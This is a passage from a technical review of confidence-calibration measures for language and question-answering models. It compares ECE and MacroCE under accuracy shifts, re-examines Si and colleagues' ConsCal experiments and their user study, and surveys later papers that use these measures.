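Counting answers gives the same result. For example, a set of 1,200 answers with GRADED's confidence values might include 120 correct ones. Two thirds of the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones have confidence 0.8, and the rest have 0.4.

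| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | Share correct at 10% accuracy | Share correct at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 270 | 0.229 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 810 | 0.047 | 0.4 |

ECE rises from 0 to 0.417, while MacroCE stays at what is, by coincidence, also 0.417. The user from the earlier example, who pays $1 for a check and $4 for a missed mistake, would leave the 350 answers at 0.8 unchecked and miss 270 mistakes. The total cost would be $1,930, compared with $1,200 for checking everything. The rise in ECE corresponds to a real loss for this user that MacroCE does not reflect.

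Correcting the confidence makes MacroCE worse. If the model's confidence values are 0.229 and 0.047 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, ECE returns to 0 and the Brier score improves from 0.267 to 0.083, but MacroCE rises from 0.417 to 0.462 because the two corrected values are closer together.

This need for correction is well known in work on classifiers. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which two classes are equally common at first and one of them later makes up 80% of cases. Even the best possible classifier for the original data, though calibrated on that data, needs correction on the new data. The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every answer, which is −2.6 in the report's earlier example. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), any error the model already had stays the same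 size in log-odds, though it may grow or shrink as a probability.

Applying the correction requires an estimate of the new accuracy. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) simulates such shifts by resampling saved predictions, much as Si and colleagues did, and tries to estimate the new mix without labels. It cautions that the estimate may not converge on the true mix if the model is miscalibrated. It also notes that rescaling leaves a probability of 0 at 0. The correction therefore cannot repair the confidence values of 0 and 1 that MacroCE tends to favour.

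### When the questions get harder

A fall in accuracy can also change MacroCE but not ECE. Suppose GRADED is given a harder test and assigns a confidence of 0.4 to 900 of its 1,000 answers and 0.8 to the other 100. If 40% of the first group and 80% of the second are correct, it gets 440 right. ECE is still 0, but MacroCE rises from 0.417 to 0.471 because confidence varies less. So neither measure is stable in general when accuracy changes. MacroCE is stable if the distribution of confidence stays the same among correct answers and among incorrect answers. ECE stays at 0 if the accuracy at each confidence level still equals that confidence.

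Real changes in difficulty can violate both conditions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared seven language models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models were half as accurate in the African languages as in English. AUROC for token-probability confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

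Randomly discarding correct English answers until English accuracy matched the African level left this gap essentially unchanged. But on the hardest tenth of English questions, as judged by the error rates of 5,226 other models, AUROC fell to 0.54. Resampling a test set is therefore a poor substitute for using harder questions. Grimbly does not report MacroCE, but it could also change if confidence on correct and wrong answers changes with difficulty.

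Across all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, but it was 0.09 lower when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. This reversal happened because the models answered many of those English questions confidently and wrongly. Matching accuracy this way also brought the AUROC gap close to zero. When Grimbly instead compared questions of equal English difficulty, between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and the weighting. Accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every difficulty level, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of a weaker confidence signal from the effect of questions being harder for the models in those languages.

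### Comparing models at matched accuracy

If ECE depends on accuracy, a stronger model may look better calibrated just because it makes fewer mistakes. Yang and colleagues examined how often this changes which of two language models looks better calibrated. They compared eight pairs drawn from 14 configurations of open models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families. Three pairs compared a small model with a large one, and five compared a model using more reasoning with the same model using less.

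They tested each pair on two datasets of factual questions (FreshQA and TriviaQA) and three that require reasoning (GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and part of LiveBench). They measured confidence in three ways: stated percentages, the model's judgement of whether its own answer was true, and agreement among ten runs.

Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the ECE gap was −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The model with higher accuracy tended to have lower ECE. A correlation like this cannot show by itself that the advantage is spurious, since better models might also be better calibrated, so Yang and colleagues compared each pair again in three ways that control for accuracy:

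- *Instance-aligned* comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This retained a median of 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%.
- *Distribution-aligned* comparison keeps all the questions but reweights the stronger model's answers to the weaker model's accuracy. If the accuracies are a_A and a_B, with a_A the higher, each correct answer gets weight a_B/a_A and each wrong one (1 − a_B)/(1 − a_A).
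- *Candidate-aligned* comparison puts both models' answers in one pool and has each model judge every answer in it.

A comparison of two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, with confidence stated as percentages, shows how much the result can depend on the choice of measure. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 41.4% of the questions correctly, and the 72-billion-parameter model answered 71.7% correctly.

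| Comparison | ECE, Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, no adjustment | 32.8 | 20.6 |
| Instance-aligned | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Distribution-aligned | 32.8 | 40.0 |
| Candidate-aligned | 28.4 | 18.6 |

The larger model's 12-point lead disappears on the shared outcomes and becomes a 7-point deficit after reweighting. The larger model keeps most of its lead when both models judge the same answers.

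Across ECE and the Brier score, the ranking reversed in 265 of 720 such comparisons (37%). For ECE alone, at least one of the three methods reversed the ranking in 86 of 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and confidence source. That count includes many near ties, and it fell to 31 when both the original and the adjusted gap had to differ clearly from zero. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points, but above that threshold they did not become steadily more common as the difference grew.

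The ranking also reversed on tasks with partial credit. On instructions with several checkable constraints and programming problems scored by the share of tests passed, the 72-billion-parameter version had the lower ECE before adjustment but the higher ECE after both instance and distribution alignment.

### What the adjustment assumes

Reweighting answers by outcome raises the Bayes problem again, because it changes the accuracy that confidence is compared with. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and so is a model that is right 40% of the time and always reports 0.4. Distribution alignment reweights the more accurate model's answers to 40% accuracy, which raises its ECE to 0.3, and leaves the other model's ECE at 0.

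Instance alignment also selects answers based on whether they are correct. If the stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker one does, 57% of the answers on the shared questions are correct, and the two models have ECEs of 0.13 and 0.17. A reversal therefore shows that the ranking would differ if the stronger model made more mistakes but kept the same confidence on its correct and wrong answers, which does not prove that the original ranking was wrong.

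Yang and colleagues say the reweighting assumes that a model's confidence in its correct answers, and in its incorrect ones, stays comparable as accuracy shifts. Grimbly's results on harder questions cast doubt on whether this usually holds. Candidate alignment avoids selecting by outcome, because both models judge the same answers, with the same share correct. But it tests how well a model judges a pool that includes another model's answers, and Yang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. They recommend distribution alignment as the default, with instance alignment as a check. The two methods agreed on whether a ranking reversed in 79% of cases. That gives some reassurance about noise, but not about an assumption that affects both methods.

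Heavy weights can also make the adjusted scores unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B got 93% of the 200 LiveBench questions right with high reasoning effort and 69% with low effort. Reweighting the high-effort answers to match the low-effort accuracy makes the 14 wrong answers count for 31% of the total. Most comparisons lost little precision, but in five of 120 the weighting cut the effective sample size by more than half. Yang and colleagues tested only open models and left for later work whether the adjusted rankings predict anything practical, such as which model is better at deciding when to abstain.

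### MacroCE as a comparison at 50% accuracy

Distribution alignment is closely connected to MacroCE because ICE and MacroCE are equal when half of the answers are correct. Reweighting a model's answers to 50% accuracy therefore turns ICE into MacroCE. The weights are 0.5/a for each correct answer and 0.5/(1 − a) for each wrong one, where a is the share of correct answers. MacroCE is thus a version of ICE that controls for accuracy by using the same 50% target for every model. In Si and colleagues' resampling test, both measures were 44.5 at 50% accuracy before temperature scaling and 42.4 after it.

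A fixed target lets researchers compare any number of models without choosing pairs, but the choice of 50% still affects the ranking. The first version of the question-answering model mentioned earlier has an error of 27.2 on correct answers and 61.7 on wrong ones, while the second has errors of 6.9 and 82.6. The two nearly tie on MacroCE. If correct answers get 35% of the weight, close to the accuracy both versions achieved, the average errors are 49.6 and 56.1, and the first version is better. If correct answers get 90%, the averages are 30.6 and 14.5, and the second version is much better. Someone who knows roughly how accurate a model will be in use has little reason to prefer the ranking at 50%.

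### One model on two tasks

Results for one small model show how much accuracy can make the two measures differ. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) asked Qwen3 4B whether each of its answers was correct. They measured its confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Two of their tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA without supporting documents. The MacroCE ranges below are bounds calculated from the accuracy and mean confidence they published for each of ten bins.

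| Task | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.5% | 0.069 | 0.773 | 0.46–0.50 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2% | 0.255 | 0.829 | 0.27–0.32 |

The model does much better on GSM8K by ECE, but better on TriviaQA by AUROC and MacroCE. On GSM8K, its mean confidence was 1.000 in nine of the ten bins, so ECE is close to the error rate of 0.075 and measures little else about the model. If the same answers were reweighted to match TriviaQA's accuracy, ECE would be above 0.4. On TriviaQA, the model did give almost no confidence to a fifth of its answers, and about four in five of those were wrong.

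However, MacroCE understates how well the GSM8K confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A constant confidence would also get a MacroCE near 0.5, but the AUROC of 0.773 is well above chance. Across the nine bins where confidence rounds to 1.000, accuracy rises from 84% in the lowest bin to about 99% in the highest. The useful differences in confidence lie beyond the third decimal place, so they hardly affect MacroCE, which averages absolute errors. A user could still rank the answers by confidence and check the lowest ones first.

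Accuracy also complicates comparisons of training methods. Xie and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Over seven tasks, average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.6% and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.809. They argue that the higher accuracy "mechanically reduced" the gap between confidence and accuracy. But this can't explain the whole reduction in ECE, because about a third of the total came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered average ECE further, to 0.117, but AUROC dropped to 0.785.

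### Very high accuracy

A model that is almost always right can get a low ECE by reporting a confidence near 1 for every answer. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can be deceptively low here, but still reports it because other work does. Qwen3 30B had an accuracy of 96.4% on GSM8K and an ECE of 0.026, less than half that of the 4B model. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.787, only slightly better than the 4B model's.

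The equal weighting in MacroCE is most useful when nearly all answers are correct. For example, two models might each get 990 of 1,000 answers right. The first reports a confidence of 1 for every answer. The second reports 0.6 for 20 answers, 12 of them correct, and 0.998 for the other 980, 978 of them correct.

| Reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every answer | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
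| 0.6 for 20 answers, 0.998 for the rest | 0 | 0.007 | 0.894 | 0.343 |

A user who checks 20 of the second model's answers finds eight of its ten mistakes. ECE and the Brier score differ by 0.01 or less between the two models, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise. MacroCE and AUROC differ greatly.

The same weighting makes MacroCE noisy at this level of accuracy, because half of the score depends on the ten wrong answers. A model can also still lower its MacroCE by reporting only confidences of 0 and 1. If the second model reported 0 for its 20 doubtful answers and 1 for the rest, its MacroCE would fall from 0.343 to 0.106, even though 12 of those 20 answers are correct.

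## The question-answering experiments behind the new measure

In 2022, Si and colleagues tested MacroCE on a system that looked up answers in Wikipedia. The system was small and specialised by today's standards. It could only answer by copying a short phrase from a passage, and it was right about a third of the time on the kind of question it was trained for.

### The system and the datasets

The system, taken from earlier work by Karpukhin and colleagues, had two parts. A *retriever* turned the question and every Wikipedia passage into vectors and returned the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's. A *reader*, a version of the language model BERT, then scored each retrieved passage for relevance and each position in it as a possible start or end of the answer.

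Si and colleagues turned these scores into confidence in two ways, which are the two versions of the model mentioned in earlier sections:

- The *joint* version takes the ten best phrases from each of the ten best passages. It adds up the passage, start and end scores for each of these 100 candidates and converts the totals into probabilities.
- The *pipeline* version keeps only the best passage and compares ten phrases from it by their start and end scores.

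In both versions, confidence is the probability of the top candidate. The pipeline version's confidence doesn't account for the chance that the retriever found the wrong passage, which probably explains why that version was more overconfident.

Si and colleagues trained the system on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and tuned the temperature on held-out questions from the same set. They then tested it on new questions from Natural Questions and, with no further tuning, on three other datasets. SQuAD has questions crowdworkers wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, TriviaQA has trivia questions from the web, and HotpotQA has questions written from a pair of paragraphs. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. Their code computes ECE with ten bins by default.

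### What temperature scaling changed

The errors here and in the rest of this section are multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Version | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | MacroCE before | MacroCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Joint | 32.9% | 27.1 | 4.0 | 43.6 | 42.5 |
| | Pipeline | 34.1% | 48.2 | 2.7 | 44.2 | 44.4 |
| HotpotQA | Joint | 24.9% | 41.0 | 12.5 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
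| | Pipeline | 22.6% | 59.6 | 8.4 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| TriviaQA | Joint | 33.6% | 25.4 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 44.3 |
| | Pipeline | 34.2% | 48.2 | 6.1 | 43.7 | 44.6 |
| SQuAD | Joint | 12.4% | 41.7 | 12.4 | 39.5 | 39.7 |
| | Pipeline | 12.2% | 62.7 | 13.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 |

ECE fell in all eight cases, by 19 to 51 points. MacroCE improved in three and got worse in five, never changing by more than 2.6 points. The difference is explained by the mean confidence on correct and wrong answers, which can be calculated from the published ICE and MacroCE values.

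| Case | Mean confidence, correct | Mean confidence, wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, joint, before | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Natural Questions, joint, after | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SQuAD, pipeline, before | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| SQuAD, pipeline, after | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

On Natural Questions, temperature scaling brought average confidence close to the accuracy, but it lowered confidence by about the same amount on correct and wrong answers, so the gap in confidence between them stayed about the same. On SQuAD, it lowered confidence more on correct answers than on wrong ones, so MacroCE rose.

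A higher temperature lowers the top candidate's confidence on every question, which increases the error on correct answers and reduces the error on wrong ones. At a very low temperature every confidence approaches 1, and at a very high one the joint version's confidence approaches 1/100 for every answer. MacroCE is 50 at both extremes. Si and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising ECE, so a different temperature might have given a much lower MacroCE. But when they tried a range of temperatures between the extremes, MacroCE stayed roughly constant.

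The joint version also had a lower (better) MacroCE on SQuAD (39.5) than on Natural Questions (43.6), although the system answered only 12% of the SQuAD questions correctly. The gap between its average confidence in correct answers and in wrong ones was larger on SQuAD.

### Other existing methods

A second comparison covered more methods, using a joint model with an accuracy of 35.2% on Natural Questions. The *constant* method gives every answer the accuracy measured on held-out questions, which was 35.75%. The other new methods work as follows:

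- The *feature-based classifier* is a support vector machine that predicts whether an answer is correct. Its inputs include the system's scores, the lengths of the question, passage and answer, and how often the answer appears in the passage and among the other candidates.
- The *neural reranker* is a larger BERT model that reads the question, passage and answer together. It learned from one correct and nine plausible but wrong answers per question, and it re-orders the system's top five candidates.
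- *Label smoothing* changes the training of the system itself, by moving a little of the target probability from the correct option to the wrong ones.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers | MacroCE | MacroCE on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 35.2% | 30.4 | 27.2 | 61.7 | 44.5 | 46.2 |
| Constant | 35.2% | 2.0 | 64.3 | 35.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
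| Temperature scaling | 35.2% | 4.7 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 42.5 | 45.6 |
| Feature-based classifier | 36.5% | 52.3 | 4.9 | 85.2 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| Neural reranker | 37.6% | 58.6 | 9.4 | 72.6 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| Label smoothing | 36.1% | 29.4 | 28.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| Label smoothing and temperature scaling | 36.1% | 5.6 | 56.4 | 30.5 | 43.5 | 46.0 |

The methods differ greatly in how much of their error comes from correct answers and how much from wrong ones. The classifier gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 0.85, while temperature scaling gave correct answers an average of only 0.46. The classifier's overconfidence may come partly from its training data, which Si and colleagues balanced so that half the answers were correct. Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted chance of being correct would raise its confidence further.

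They conclude that none of these methods reduces MacroCE. That is slightly too strong for Natural Questions, where the reranker lowered it by 3.5 points and temperature scaling by 2, but on HotpotQA no method lowered it by as much as one point.

The reranker's published figures are also inconsistent. Its accuracy and the two halves of its macro-averaged error imply an ICE of 48.8, yet its ECE is given as 58.6, and ECE can't exceed ICE. The same two halves appear in Si and colleagues' earlier draft, where the reranker's accuracy was 35.6% instead of 37.6%, so the final table may mix results from two runs. It is therefore uncertain whether the reranker was the best existing method on Natural Questions.

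### Confidence from agreement between checkpoints

Si and colleagues concluded that a model's final output doesn't contain enough information to separate right answers from wrong ones, and looked for more in its training. Their *consistency calibration*, or ConsCal, builds on a 2020 method by Swayamdipta and colleagues that uses a model's behaviour during training to find difficult examples. It assumes that an answer is more trustworthy if the model settled on it early and kept it. The procedure is:

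1. Save several checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. The main experiments used five.
2. Take the last checkpoint's answer as the system's answer. Earlier checkpoints are less accurate, so they don't vote on it.
3. Count how many checkpoints give the same answer.
4. Report a confidence of 1 if the count is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold was chosen using held-out Natural Questions data. According to the earlier draft, Si and colleagues chose the value that minimised MacroCE. In one example, the model's answer switched late in training between a song's original singer and another performer, and its final answer was wrong. Temperature scaling lowered the confidence in this answer but left it too high, whereas ConsCal set it to 0.

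On Natural Questions, ConsCal had an ECE of 33.1 and a MacroCE of 31.7. Its MacroCE was nearly 11 points lower than that of temperature scaling. On HotpotQA, its MacroCE was 39.0, against 45.6 for temperature scaling. The number of checkpoints made little difference. MacroCE on Natural Questions was 31.8 with 9 checkpoints and 30.6 with 17.

ConsCal accepted 74% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones. About 52% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 18% of those it rejected and 35% overall, so its decisions are useful but far from reliable as a filter.

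When confidence is always 0 or 1, ECE is the share of answers wrongly accepted or rejected, which was about a third for ConsCal. A system that rejected every answer would do almost as well, with an ECE of 35.2, but its MacroCE would be 50. On HotpotQA, where 24.5% of answers were correct, rejecting everything would give an ECE of 24.5, much better than ConsCal's 41.3. ConsCal's advantage in MacroCE on HotpotQA depends on the measure's weights, which at that accuracy make rejecting a correct answer about three times as bad as accepting a wrong one.

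### Is it the training history or just several models?

To test whether any group of models would provide the same signal, Si and colleagues trained five models from different random seeds, took the majority answer, and set confidence by agreement in the same way. This *ensemble* had a MacroCE of 32.2 on Natural Questions and 41.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 31.7 and 39.0 for ConsCal. They take this as evidence that training history matters beyond the effect of combining models.

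The evidence for that is weak. The Natural Questions test has 3,610 questions, so by the formula given earlier, ConsCal's MacroCE has a standard error of about 0.8 points, nearly twice the difference between the two methods. The order reverses for the pipeline version on HotpotQA, where the ensemble scores 41.3 and ConsCal scores 41.8. The ensemble also gives different answers, and its accuracy on Natural Questions is 37.8%, so the two scores average over different sets of right and wrong answers. A firmer advantage of ConsCal is that it needs one training run instead of five.

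Better evidence that checkpoints carry useful information comes from image classification. *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method, which rejects images if the intermediate models' predictions differed too much from the final model's, especially late in training. With errors among the kept images limited to 1% on CIFAR-10, the method kept 86.4% of the images, while using the network's own top probability kept 79.1%. On a set of house-number photographs with a limit of 0.5%, the figures were 88.1% and 70.0%.

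This test depends only on the order of the scores, so pushing them towards 0 and 1 could not have improved the result. But a rival method that changes how the network is trained did about as well. A later thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), continues this line of work.

Most users of commercial language models have no access to training checkpoints, but they can compare repeated answers from one model. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested 20 language models on scientific questions and found that answer consistency gives reliable confidence estimates.

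### How much of the gain comes from reporting only 0 or 1

Unlike temperature scaling, ConsCal uses new information and outputs only 0 or 1. As an earlier section showed, converting confidence to 0 or 1 at the best threshold can never make MacroCE worse, so this conversion could lower the score by itself.

Si and colleagues included a *binary baseline* to test whether binary confidence alone explains ConsCal's low MacroCE. The baseline ranks answers by the model's ordinary confidence and gives a 1 to the highest and a 0 to the rest, with the share of 1s equal to the accuracy on held-out questions. Their main results table lists its MacroCE on Natural Questions as 53.2, which would make it the worst method in the comparison. They argue from this baseline that ConsCal's low MacroCE is "not just due to the binary confidence".

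The main table's MacroCE of 53.2 is a mistake. The appendix lists an error of 53.22 on correct answers and 29.77 on wrong ones, with a MacroCE of 41.50, so the main table shows only the error on correct answers. A MacroCE of 53.2 would also have been surprising, because it would mean that the verdicts were worse than giving every answer the same verdict, even though the confidence values behind them were higher on correct answers. The earlier draft by Si and colleagues gives 43.4 for this baseline in a previous set of runs and lists both components correctly, so the mistake probably arose during revision.

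With the right number, the binary baseline beats temperature scaling (41.5 against 42.5) without any new information. The appendix has enough results to separate the two changes. The table below shows MacroCE on Natural Questions. "Graded" confidence can take intermediate values, and for agreement it is the share of models that gave the answer.

| Source of confidence | Joint, graded | Joint, 0 or 1 | Pipeline, graded | Pipeline, 0 or 1 |
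|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own scores | 44.5 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 36.4 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 42.5 | – | 44.6 | – |
| Agreement among five checkpoints | 35.5 | 31.7 | 34.7 | 31.2 |
| Agreement among five separate models | 40.2 | 32.2 | 40.1 | 32.2 |

Reporting confidence as only 0 or 1 improves MacroCE for every source of confidence in both the joint and pipeline versions. It accounts for 3.0 of the 12.7 points between the uncalibrated model and ConsCal in the joint version, and 8.4 of 13.6 in the pipeline version. The ensemble also depends heavily on it, since with graded confidence the joint ensemble is only about two points better than temperature scaling.

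Binary confidence still doesn't explain the whole gain. Among methods that report only 0 or 1, checkpoint agreement is 9.8 points better than the model's own scores in the joint version and 5.2 points better in the pipeline version. Among graded methods, it is 7.0 and 9.8 points better than temperature scaling. On HotpotQA, its advantage in 0-or-1 form is smaller, at 5.4 and 2.9 points. But the correct figure shows that agreement and 0-or-1 reporting both helped, whereas the printed 53.2 implied that 0-or-1 reporting hurt the score by almost nine points and that agreement accounted for more than the entire improvement.

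Even the 9.8-point gap may overstate ConsCal's advantage over the binary baseline. Si and colleagues tuned ConsCal's threshold to minimise MacroCE on held-out data, and it accepted about half of the answers, while the baseline had to accept a fixed 36%. A tuned threshold might have lowered the baseline's score below 41.5, but they did not report one. The graded comparison is also weak, because MacroCE rewards spread, and agreement shares spread over most of the scale while temperature scaling compresses confidence. They did not report AUROC, which ignores spread and would have helped to show how much better agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

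The appendix's ECE values also call for some caution. The four listed for graded agreement among 17 checkpoints (44.46, 44.78, 46.21 and 47.72) match the uncalibrated model's four MacroCE values exactly, so they were probably copied from the wrong column. This doesn't affect the MacroCE results.

### Does better MacroCE help people?

To test whether ConsCal helps users, Si and colleagues had 20 annotators each judge the same 100 answers the system gave to Natural Questions. Of these answers, 35% were correct. The annotators were split into four groups of five. One group saw no confidence scores, and the other three saw raw confidence, temperature-scaled confidence and ConsCal's score of 0 or 1, respectively.

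The main result is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that annotators accepted. The last column is the approximate share of all 100 judgements that were right, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Confidence shown | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right judgements |
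|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Raw | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 50% |
| Temperature-scaled | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 58% |
| ConsCal | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 65% |
| ConsCal, always followed | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 68% |

The last row is the score from accepting every answer marked 1 and rejecting every answer marked 0, without annotators. The annotators who saw ConsCal's verdicts sometimes overruled them, and did worse as a result.

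An annotator who accepted all 100 answers would get an F1 of 0.52, higher than the groups that saw no confidence or raw confidence. One who rejected them all would be right 65% of the time, the same as the group that saw ConsCal. The annotators found the task hard, and even the best display helped them only modestly.

Si and colleagues emphasise that MacroCE ranks the three kinds of confidence in the same order as the annotators' F1 scores, while ECE ranks ConsCal last. Three methods can be ranked in six orders, so a random ranking would match one time in six. Si and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the F1 scores. Each group had five people, all groups judged the same 100 answers, and recall depends on only 35 of them. The difference in recall between the temperature-scaled and ConsCal groups is between one and two answers per person.

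The results also give some support to ECE. Switching from raw to temperature-scaled confidence raised F1 by 0.06, while ECE improved by almost 26 points and MacroCE by only two. Switching from temperature scaling to ConsCal raised F1 by 0.04, though MacroCE improved by nearly 11 points. Lowering inflated confidence to a realistic level apparently helped the annotators at least as much as better separating correct answers from wrong ones, though the groups were too small to be sure.

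The task favoured ConsCal because annotators had to accept or reject each answer, and ConsCal gave them a verdict based on an already tuned threshold. Those who saw temperature-scaled confidence, which averaged 0.46 on correct answers and 0.31 on wrong ones across the full test, had to choose their own threshold. Anyone who accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected many of the correct ones. Showing a fifth group the binary baseline's verdicts would have separated the benefit of agreement from the benefit of a ready-made verdict.

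People can learn to correct for confidence that is consistently too high or too low if they find out which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge whether an AI was correct from its confidence alone, with feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. With overconfident scores, participants judged 55% of the first ten cases correctly and 87% of the last ten. With scores centred on 0.5, accuracy rose from 62% to 86%.

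This supports Si and colleagues' emphasis on separation for users who get regular feedback. Users without feedback are more like the participants in their first trials, when overconfidence did lower performance. In a further condition, where higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, as with the stock forecasts of Yates's Analyst B, 44% of participants did not exceed 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials. MacroCE's penalty for reversed confidence therefore fits the way many people behave.

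Other user studies asked for graded decisions or measured reliance. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, with 30 participants for each type of forecast. Recalibrating the forecasts reduced ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. Decisions followed the forecasts most closely when the researchers also moved the calibrated probabilities towards 0 and 1, to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than stated and low ones as higher. This suggests that more extreme numbers influence people more, though following a forecast more closely doesn't always lead to a better decision.

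In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), participants also used confidence scores when deciding whether to agree with a language model. The scores helped the weakest performers most and had less effect on average accuracy. The paper calls this result preliminary.

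## Later measures and what studies of language models report

Two question-answering studies used MacroCE soon after Si and colleagues proposed it, but neither shows clearly how its rankings differ from those of ECE. Later proposals still consider wrong answers separately but use them differently in the score.

### Two studies that used MacroCE

In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to find answers in a passage, using SQuAD questions and variants generated by larger models. They then trained a second model, the *calibrator*, on 500 examples to predict whether RoBERTa's answer was correct. The simplest calibrator used only RoBERTa's own probability. Others also used estimates, from a method called SHAP, of how much different kinds of word had influenced the answer.

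They chose MacroCE because errors can cancel out within ECE's bins, and they published no ECE figures, so their results can't show where the two measures disagree. They also published an "AUC" next to each MacroCE. This is probably the measure used in earlier work by Ye and Durrett, whose set-up they followed, rather than AUROC. That measure is the area under a curve of answer quality as the system answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Like AUROC, it depends on the order of the confidence values and not on their size.

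| Test set | Calibrator's input | AUC | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with distracting sentences | Probability only | 68.5 | 0.474 |
| | With SHAP | 84.3 | 0.471 |
| TriviaQA | Probability only | 58.3 | 0.539 |
| | With SHAP | 71.8 | 0.545 |

SHAP greatly improved the ranking of answers on both test sets, but MacroCE hardly changed, and on TriviaQA it got slightly worse. A MacroCE above 0.5 means that wrong answers had higher average confidence than correct ones, which is odd for a calibrator that ranks answers well. This is possible in principle. For example, if three correct answers have confidence 0.6, a fourth has 0, and every wrong answer has 0.5, AUROC is 0.75 and MacroCE is 0.525. The two columns may instead use different confidence values, such as the chance that an answer is correct in one and the calibrator's certainty about its own verdict in the other.

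Sachdeva and colleagues report that the added training questions improved MacroCE by about 6%. On TriviaQA, the best versions reduced it from 0.539 to 0.507, which is still slightly worse than the 0.5 a model would get by giving every answer the same confidence. The distance from 0.5 is therefore more informative than the percentage change, which is easy to misread.

*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* reports both measures. It tested how the wording of a prompt affects the confidence of GPT-3, an early large language model, on 229 yes-or-no questions and 100 short-answer questions. With the paper's own prompt, FaR, the model lists relevant facts and their sources, reasons about them, and then answers. Confidence came either from token probabilities or from *P(True)*, the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer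 is true. The main results average the two methods. Errors here are multiplied by 100.

| Prompt | ECE, average | MacroCE, average | ECE, token | MacroCE, token | ECE, P(True) | MacroCE, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.3 | 54.6 | 25.5 | 67.8 | 35.1 | 41.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 29.6 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 82.6 | 34.3 | 42.0 |
| Follow-up questions first | 26.0 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 72.0 |
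| Majority of ten answers | 34.7 | 67.6 | 35.9 | 97.9 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| FaR | 22.8 | 47.0 | 13.9 | 52.9 | 31.6 | 41.0 |

When results are averaged across token probabilities and P(True), MacroCE and ECE rank the eight existing prompts differently. The standard prompt has the best MacroCE but only the fifth-best ECE, while asking follow-up questions first gives the best ECE. The paper concludes that more elaborate prompts can improve calibration overall but harm it on individual answers. The separate results for each confidence method support this less clearly. With token probabilities, follow-up questions score better than the standard prompt on both measures. With P(True), the two prompts have nearly the same ECE, but the standard prompt has a much better MacroCE. The apparent conflict comes from averaging these two different results.

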